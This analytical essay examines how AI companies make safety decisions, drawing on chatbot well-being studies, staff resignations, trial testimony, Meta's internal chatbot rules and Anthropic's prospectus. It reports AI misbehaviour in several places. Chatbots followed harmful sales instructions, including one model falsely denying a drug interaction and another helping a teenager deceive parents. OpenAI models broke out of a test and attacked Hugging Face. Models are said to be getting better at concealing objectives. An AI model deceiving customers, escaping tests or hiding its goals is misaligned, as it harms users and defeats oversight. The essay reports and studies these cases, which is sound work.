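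People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, had less contact with others, and showed more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

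*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's companion paper (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. People who had less contact with others at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of -0.09). Time spent with the chatbot correlated more strongly with the change in social contact (-0.217), but this still accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Phang and colleagues state that this exploratory analysis can't identify causes.

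The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who did earned $100. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, so few of them resembled the most devoted users.

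The evidence about the types of chatbot is better because people were randomly assigned to them. Among people who used their chatbot for the same amount of time, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people talked, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal usage therefore loses some of the benefit of randomisation, because people who talked for ten minutes by text may differ from those who did so by voice.

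People used the chatbot most when it had the engaging voice, but that voice didn't produce the worst results. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was the one associated with less social contact and more problematic use than text. A feature that increases use is therefore not necessarily worse for users. The trial didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, so it offers little direct evidence about sycophancy.

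Averages can hide a small group of users who are emotionally involved with a chatbot. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional involvement, but for a few people some signs appeared in over half of their conversations. These people would rank among the product's biggest successes on an engagement metric, whether the chatbot was making them lonelier or they had come to it because they were lonely.

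### Instructions to make a sale

Models may also face pressure from businesses that use them to serve customers. A business can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which its customers usually don't see. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested what happens when these instructions conflict with a customer's safety. They wrote 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping, and ran each with five system prompts. The mildest prompt set no commercial goal, while the most extreme made revenue the only measure of success and told the model to leave out warnings that might put a customer off.

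One AI model played the customer and another scored the chatbot's answers from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully followed the harmful instructions). The average score was 1.08 with no commercial goal and about six times as high with the most extreme instructions. Six of the eight models scored 7 or more in 17% to 41% of scenarios. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 falsely told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. None of the models became significantly more cautious as the possible harm grew more serious, and five became less cautious.

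Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had no scores of 7 or above, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had them in only 2% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the scores. However, judges from OpenAI and Google favoured Claude models by similar margins, and human scores for 100 conversations agreed closely with Claude's. Commercial instructions don't explain every failure. In one of the worst conversations, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old deceive their parents about a trip to Syria, although its instructions were to put customer safety first.

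This experiment tested models rather than companies, and it involved no managers with sales targets. But all eight models received the same instructions, so the large differences between them suggest that a lab can train a model to resist commercial pressure. Petrova and Burden think the best model's training probably covered conflicts between a business and its customers. Their results can't show whether Anthropic had to give up any sales to achieve this.

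## What employees say about how decisions are made

Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who called OpenAI bottom-up and meritocratic, had earlier co-founded Segment. He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and stayed for about a year, working on Codex, a tool that writes and edits software. He had no quarrel with the company, and few people have described a frontier lab's working habits in as much detail as he did in *Reflections on OpenAI*, published in July 2025.

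When he arrived and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI has since started making one. His team leader told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Managers mostly got a problem solved by making a researcher curious about it. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. Teams also chose for themselves how to build software, so he came across about half a dozen libraries that did much the same job.

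Other parts of his account describe more top-down decisions. In November 2024, months before his team started writing the product, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent. Senior executives, including Sam Altman, commented regularly on Slack, the messaging service the whole company runs on. Once the company picked a direction, it went "all in". Staff were free to explore, but the company as a whole committed to launches, and most safety decisions come up when it makes that commitment.

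The Codex launch also shows how production pressure can feel to employees. About 17 people took the product from its first lines of code to release in seven weeks, working most weekends and most nights until 11 or midnight. When they needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet the launch date, they had two the next day. French-Owen remembers it as one of the highlights of his career, so he might not have reported any harmful pressure if a survey had asked him about it. He lists what the team built, including internet access for the agent, and doesn't mention a safety review. The omission is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, since another team may have handled it.

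He says that safety gets more attention at OpenAI than its online critics think. Many people worked on it, mostly on what he calls practical risks: hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as AI that rapidly improves itself or seeks power. His account comes from working on a product team while the company grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and he warns that teams differed a great deal.

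Neither his list of practical risks nor his list of theoretical ones includes flattery, although OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update while he worked there. The distinction also soon became outdated. A year after he wrote, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which is closer to his theoretical risks than to his practical ones.

### Problems that nobody finds interesting

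At a company that works like this, someone who notices a problem and cares about it can start on a fix without permission. But French-Owen thinks a research problem probably won't get worked on if people consider it boring or already solved. He says this about research in general, so applying it to safety is an inference, but a good deal of safety work is dull, such as rerunning old tests after a small update, reading logs in which nothing happens, and checking that last year's safeguard still works.

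Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 engineers each have a 5% chance of taking up an interesting safety problem and a 1% chance of taking up a dull one, and that nobody assigns either. The chance that somebody takes up the interesting problem is 64%, and for the dull one it is 18%. If the staff triples, as OpenAI's did, those chances rise to 95% and 45%, so the dull problem is still more likely than not to have no owner. The real odds may be worse, because people in a large company tend to assume that a colleague is already working on a problem. A manager who knows about the dull problem could assign it to someone.

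*Reflections on OpenAI* also suggests that dull work does get done at OpenAI, if sometimes late. The automated checks on the company's main codebase failed more often than French-Owen expected, which he blames on fast growth and a shortage of tools. He adds that internal teams were working hard to fix this.

Public complaints can also lead someone at a company to take responsibility for a problem. A friend of French-Owen's joked that the company ran on Twitter "vibes", and French-Owen says that vibes mattered as much as the analytics on usage and retention.

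Small projects at OpenAI attracted people as they showed promise, which puts a worry that nobody can yet demonstrate at a disadvantage. If a tester is right about a danger and the company listens, the harm doesn't happen, so there is no visible evidence that the tester was right.

### Resignations in protest

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in the month French-Owen joined. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes a public post in which he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities, and he complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed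 to doing it.

Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had run the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever left days before Leike, but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike's and French-Owen's accounts don't really contradict each other, because French-Owen arrived as OpenAI was breaking up its best-known team for long-term risks and found that the company worked mostly on nearer-term risks.

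Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, after two years of helping to shape its safety policies and how it built and priced its models. She objected to the advertisements OpenAI had begun to show in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) notes that she accepts advertising in principle, since models are expensive to run. She worried that a company selling advertisements would be tempted to manipulate people using what they had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs.

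OpenAI said it would label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Hitzig argued that the company was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules", though she didn't claim that it had broken this promise. If her prediction about the business model is right, it won't matter much whether engineers or executives make the decisions, because both will have the same financial incentives. As an alternative, Hitzig points to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members govern the use of their own health data and elect an ethics board to review requests for it. A similar arrangement would give users a say in decisions, which they don't get at a company run by either its engineers or its executives.

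Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in the same week. He led its Safeguards Research team and had worked on the causes of sycophancy and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His farewell letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, drew wide attention for the sentence "The world is in peril". He wrote of the company that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he praised his colleagues for being willing to make hard decisions.

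The letter doesn't identify any decision that these pressures changed. In a footnote, Sharma says he wrote more about the pressures in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability, but that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his work, and said he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. That may have corrected readers' impression of his rank, but it didn't address his complaint, which contained little that anyone could have answered.

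### "Neither company is acting responsibly"

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as careful.

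If Coxon is right, a company's culture affects how its staff feel about the race more than whether they take part. He was much milder about Anthropic's actual conduct, telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. But he feared that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED in another interview that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

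The same man made the charge of irresponsibility and said, in the same week, that Anthropic isn't currently cutting corners. The two statements are consistent if he means that no private company should be developing this technology under such competition, however careful its procedures, which is how Stanciuc (2026) reads him in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. On that reading, his resignation is evidence about the competition between AI companies, and only weak evidence about how Anthropic tests or releases a model. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months.

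Neither company immediately responded to reporters. Anthropic later told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI, and it has argued for legally enforceable ways for competing developers to coordinate. Coxon wants similar coordination, starting with an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict AI that improves itself.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking for himself, said that employees' concern increased with seniority. He said companies keep building because of commercial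 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Marks's remark counts against the idea that worried researchers are confronting complacent bosses. It also makes Anthropic's culture harder to judge from its decisions, because leaders who are deeply worried and think their rivals are worse have a reason to hurry.

Leike alleged that safety had already lost priority to products, while Hitzig and Coxon mostly predicted that it would. Sharma described pressure but didn't say what it had changed. Hitzig objected to a specific product decision, but none of the four identified a model that their employer would have tested for longer or held back without the pressure. Their statements are good evidence that people close to the work felt this pressure.

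### xAI under Elon Musk

Former staff of xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build the chatbot Grok, describe the opposite of what French-Owen saw at OpenAI. Two former employees, speaking anonymously, told The Verge in February 2026 that xAI's disregard for safety had disillusioned them. One called safety a dead organisation at the company. The other said Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

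In January 2026, a month before they spoke, people on Musk's social network X were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries objected. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and some days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Musk's dislike of restrictions may well have led to the images, but the former employees described his attitude in general. Their accounts don't show who decided what the image tool would refuse, or whether anyone at xAI had proposed a stricter limit beforehand. A bottom-up company could have launched the same tool because a small team thought it would be popular and nobody had listed the ways to abuse it. The stronger evidence for top-down control is that a known and easily demonstrated harm continued for days, because ordinary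 staff can fix such a fault quickly if they are free to.

By mid-February, half of xAI's founders had left. Two of them, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within about a day of each other. Both posted friendly public farewells, while Musk suggested that he had pushed them out, and none of the three mentioned safety in those statements.

Outsiders know less about daily decisions at Google DeepMind and Meta. Mills notes that researchers from Google have also resigned over safety, usually after years there. OpenAI had hired so many engineers from Meta that it reminded French-Owen of Meta's early days, with a blockbuster consumer app and a "desire to move really quickly". This suggests that employees can bring one company's habits to another.

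### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs signed a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, while Nolan reports more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support a mechanism that would help to "deliberately pace" AI development. They argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down by itself.

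Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that the letter's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. It was therefore not a staff revolt against management, and an engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. The demand was also addressed to the US government, so a company could endorse it without immediately changing anything itself.

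The government did not take up the July statement over the summer, and Trump administration officials continued to resist efforts to rein in AI development. The statement's effect inside the labs is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work soon afterwards, and Nolan suggests that growing concern among staff was part of the reason. But both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, which would have been enough reason to pause. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the statement in July, and in September he wrote that he favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules.

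Signing the statement therefore didn't commit anyone to stopping a particular training run. The statement may still have made it respectable for executives to talk about slowing down, as Amodei did at length that September. That effect would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the break-ins.

Lab employees have used their collective power more forcefully at least once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff had a specific demand, a deadline and an offer of jobs at Microsoft, none of which "Pacing the Frontier" had. But more power for employees may not lead to more caution, since the board they defeated was responsible for overseeing the company.

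### Interviews with ethics staff

Academic interviews offer a check on these public statements because researchers can also talk to people who haven't resigned. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley technology companies. They identified three "logics", or habits of thought, that shaped this work: meritocracy, faith in technical solutions and faith in the market. In the meritocratic view, talented engineers are the right people to solve any hard problem, including ethical ones. Colleagues with less technical standing and people outside the company who are affected by the product then have trouble being heard.

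French-Owen says approvingly that the best ideas tend to win. He may be right about ideas for products and research, where a trial will usually show who was correct. But in safety decisions, people also disagree about what counts as safe enough, and engineering skill doesn't settle that.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found in its interviews that ethics staff mostly lack the authority to give orders, so they rely on relationships with the right people in product teams, which frequent reorganisations destroy. Raising a concern is also a personal risk for them, particularly if they come from a marginalised group. French-Owen admires OpenAI for changing direction "on a dime" and moving engineers between teams overnight. This flexibility helps product teams, but a safety employee may spend six months persuading a manager who is then moved to other work.

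Companies also reorganise their safety teams. Less than two years after breaking up its Superalignment team, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person group responsible for keeping the company's work true to its founding mission. The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was wrapping up, and he became the company's "chief futurist". Companies usually defend such changes by saying that moving specialists into ordinary teams spreads their knowledge, which it can, but it also removes a group whose job is to object.

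The interviews mostly covered general technology companies and took place before the largest AI launches. The people interviewed worked on issues such as fairness and privacy, which companies may take less seriously than the risk of a cyberattack. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing how concerns get lost than for estimating how often this happens at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Is either style safer?

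A bottom-up company can let any team go ahead with a launch, or let any team stop one. These rules have nearly opposite effects. Suppose four teams, roughly the number that had Codex prototypes, are judging a dangerous feature, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe.

| Who decides | Chance that the dangerous feature launches |
|---|---|
| Any one team may launch it | 34% |
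| A single leader decides, with the same 10% chance of error | 10% |
| All four teams must agree | 0.01% |

Requiring all four teams to agree also blocks some safe features. If each team has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe feature dangerous, the four will block a safe feature 34% of the time. Colleagues read the same test results and work under the same deadline, so their errors are never really independent, and the real gaps between the rows are smaller. Even so, the number of people who can approve or block a feature matters more here than their seniority.

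French-Owen describes employees having a great deal of freedom to start projects but says almost nothing about who could stop them. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so decisions about the most serious risks are ultimately made at the top.

Top-down control makes safety depend on whoever is in charge. At xAI, if the two former employees are right, this left Grok with fewer protections. At Anthropic, it allowed Amodei to delay training the next model, which a research team would have struggled to do alone. Leaders can also assign dull work to specific people and protect their time for it. This is one way to show the commitment that mattered in the research on workplace injuries.

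Neither style's record supports a general claim. xAI and OpenAI have both had serious failures, and they differ in age, products and ownership as well as in how they make decisions. A reasonable guess is that a lab does best if junior staff are free to look for problems and report them, while a named person must answer their objections before a launch and cannot quietly skip that step. Error budgets in ordinary software work roughly like this. No employee of a frontier lab has yet described a launch that such a rule delayed.

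### Who speaks, and about what

People who leave in protest are more likely to publish their reasons than people who are content or just tired. French-Owen attributes about 70% of departures by OpenAI's leaders to how fast growth changes their jobs. In 2024, during an earlier wave of complaints, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that people still badly wanted to work there. The Codex team was also happy, but employees' contentment doesn't prove that a company is safe.

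Former employees who stay on good terms with a company have their own reasons to be tactful. French-Owen was conflicted about leaving and thought he might go back. He was also proud of a product he had helped launch a few weeks earlier.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his, so he had no financial reason to flatter the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it more harshly than Anthropic. His comparison of the two is somewhat more credible because it went against his financial interest in OpenAI, though his short time at Anthropic weakens it.

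Some employees also move from one company to another in protest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about governance, according to ABC15, and Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he quit the industry. If the most worried people keep leaving one lab for another, the second will have a more cautious staff even if both started with identical rules. Some apparent differences in how the companies make decisions may therefore come from who was willing to work there.

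Publicity also affects which employee statements reach the public. Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views within about a day, but far fewer people will have read the interviews in which he said that Anthropic was not cutting corners. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports Coxon's claim that many executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and admit to fear in private.

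Employees can now keep their jobs after saying publicly that AI might kill everyone, as Hubinger and Marks did. It seems much harder to say publicly who wanted to delay which model and who overruled them. Sharma wrote an account of the pressures at Anthropic but isn't allowed to publish it. A court can order a company to hand over such documents.

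## Sworn testimony, internal documents and company filings

Two lawsuits have made testimony and internal documents public. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former executives and directors testified about how OpenAI reviewed its models. In the other, New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal Meta messages about chatbots and children. In October 2026, Anthropic published a stock-market prospectus, which describes the company's risks and who controls it.

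### What an oath adds, and what lawyers leave out

Unlike someone posting on X, a witness under oath commits a crime by knowingly lying and can be questioned by the other side's lawyers about anything left out. Emails and memos written at the time of a decision are useful because their writers didn't yet know how things would turn out. Someone recalling a 2023 launch in 2026 knows which executives later fell out, and may sincerely remember more alarm than they felt.

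Lawyers choose which testimony and documents a jury sees. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission, so his lawyers looked for broken promises and signs of dishonesty. Evidence that a model had gone through review without trouble would not have helped them. OpenAI's lawyers had little reason to present it either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, they argued in closing that Musk had never attached conditions to his donations, a claim that no safety record could prove or disprove.

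OpenAI's defence was selective too. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* noted that during Musk's testimony nobody had yet mentioned the racist posts and sexualised images produced by his chatbot, Grok. OpenAI may have been saving the subject for later, or avoiding it because the law on chatbot behaviour is unsettled.

Most people learn about testimony from news reports, which can disagree. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, accused Sam Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she made this accusation about Musk.

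### Murati and the Deployment Safety Board

In her most specific evidence, Murati testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model didn't need a release review by the Deployment Safety Board (which is separate from OpenAI's board of directors). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

Murati testified that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went to the safety board anyway. AIChief's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, which reprints a report by The Verge, describes this as testimony that Altman lied. Futurism's *Under Oath* says more cautiously that he told her something incorrect. Murati's evidence covers only what each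 man told her, so Kwon could have said something conditional that Altman took as clearance.

By her account, the review took place only because one executive didn't take the word of Sam Altman, the chief executive. A less suspicious or busier colleague might have let the model launch without review. If OpenAI had required the safety board's recorded approval before any launch, Altman's statement would have made no difference, whether it was a lie or a mistake. Her account doesn't show that the review found anything wrong with the model, or why Altman would have wanted to avoid the review.

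Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to criticise Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, so she is harder to dismiss as an enemy. She called her criticism "completely management related", which weakens any claim that she thought OpenAI was launching dangerous models.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If Murati was talking about the same model, the first claim contradicts her sworn testimony that it did go to the safety board. Molo put the claim to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500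 an hour, answered on the assumption that Molo would prove his facts. He gave an opinion about what directors should tolerate, which adds no evidence that a release skipped review.

### Campbell and the test in India

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). She told the jury that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. In late 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she didn't see one that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

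In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This is probably the main disagreement between her and Altman. If OpenAI can make AI safer only by building the leading models, it needs products to pay for them, and a shift towards products isn't evidence that it cares less about safety. If it could do as much good through research alone, the shift is a distraction. Campbell saw the shift herself, but others who saw it could disagree about whether it was necessary.

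She also testified about a test of GPT-4 in India that began before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, had written in 2025 that Microsoft ran this test in late 2022. According to Hagey, the independent directors learned about the test from an employee, after a six-hour board meeting in which no executive had mentioned it.

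This is a clearer failure than the one Murati described, because real users got the model before the joint safety board had reviewed it. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's leaders, since Microsoft ran the test and the joint procedure was new. The directors' complaint is stronger evidence about them, because OpenAI's executives could have reported the breach whoever was to blame.

### What the directors were told

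OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to put the mission ahead of profit. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the board depended on executives to keep it informed, and she said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. She also testified that she had heard others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

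Helen Toner, another former director, said that no single incident caused Altman's dismissal in November 2023. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence needs support from a more independent source. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and its executives may not have thought it important enough to take to the board. Failing to tell the board about the launch also doesn't mean that OpenAI skipped safety tests.

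The best evidence from the time is a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, wrote to the board in 2023. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote it. The memo isn't neutral, because he wrote it for directors who were considering whether to remove Altman, and he said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He then signed a letter supporting Altman's return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he signed to try to save the company from destruction, so his signature doesn't show that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

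Altman rejected this picture of him, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he said that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He also accused Musk of having wanted control of OpenAI for himself, and said that its founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence. Musk's motives are relevant to whether he deserved to win, but not to whether the legal department had cleared Murati's model.

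On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe. The judge had already made clear that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. No court has ruled on whether Altman misled Murati or the directors, or on whether anyone broke the review rules in India.

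### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved rules that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to an internal document that Reuters reported on in August 2025. The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, was more than 200 pages long and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. The rules also allowed a chatbot to produce false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

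Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples in question were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. The document also set limits, such as a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and stated that acceptable answers weren't necessarily ideal. But several departments had approved the rules without removing those passages, so it is hard to see how a single careless author could explain them.

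Evidence from the New Mexico case covers decisions made at a more senior level. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms and obtained employees' emails and messages, some of which became public in January 2026. These emails and messages show that child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to chatbots designed for romantic companionship. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers responsible for AI had refused, calling it a "Mark decision". According to notes from a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, with an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship".

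The state argues that Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's recommendations. Meta replied that the attorney general had cherry-picked the documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep younger users from accessing explicit chatbots and to stop adults from creating underage ones for romance. Both could be partly right, since Zuckerberg may have accepted the strictest limits and refused the broader ones. The published messages are also other people's accounts of his decisions, and a manager who wants to end an argument has a reason to say the boss has already settled it.

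Even so, this is better evidence of an overruled objection than anything from the OpenAI trial. Safety staff proposed a specific control, somebody senior refused it, and the company launched without it, so it is fairly clear that Meta would have used the control if the staff had been in charge. The reason for the refusal is less clear. The reason recorded in the meeting notes is the principle of free choice, with no mention of a usage target. That principle would suit a company that wants people to spend time with its chatbots, but Zuckerberg may also believe in it.

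### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the prospectus a company publishes before it first sells shares on the stock market. Investors can sue if it omits or misstates something important, which encourages companies to be frank about bad news. It also encourages them to list every risk they can think of, since disclosed risks are harder to sue over. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its list. A longer list doesn't necessarily mean that a company is more careful.

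Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but some of its other warnings bear more directly on safety decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly perform its safety research. Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It also says that it may discover some abilities only after releasing a model, and that models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

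A company could prevent that last problem by waiting until it had finished its evaluations. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic tells investors its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. He also thinks it plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Prospectuses are sales documents, so Anthropic may be more willing to accept delays than it tells investors, and it announced a delay about a month after filing.

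Anthropic's growth plans depend on individual users as well as businesses. It calls consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) contrasts this with the company's admission that regular use may affect mental health in ways that nobody fully understands yet. So although Anthropic earns mainly from businesses, it still has a reason to make its chatbot pleasant to use. It has also signed long-term agreements for computing power, most of which it can't cancel, so it will owe that money even if it holds back a model. The New Republic puts the agreements at $475 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion.

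### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Control is split among several groups.

| Holder | What they can vote on |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
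| The seven founders, through a shared company | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| Other employees | A few specified matters |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| Business partners holding non-voting shares | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Outside investors can't force Anthropic to launch a model, even if they buy every share on offer. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it can replace the directors who could. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, so Amodei doesn't control it alone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

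These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholder pressure more than they limit the leaders' own power. Mowshowitz notes that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust. Altman and his staff won a similar fight against OpenAI's directors in 2023, and Anthropic's rules give its founders and staff a formal way to do the same. The trustees will also need accurate information about models and tests, and they will get much of it from the executives they oversee. McCauley testified about what happens when directors stop trusting the information executives give them.

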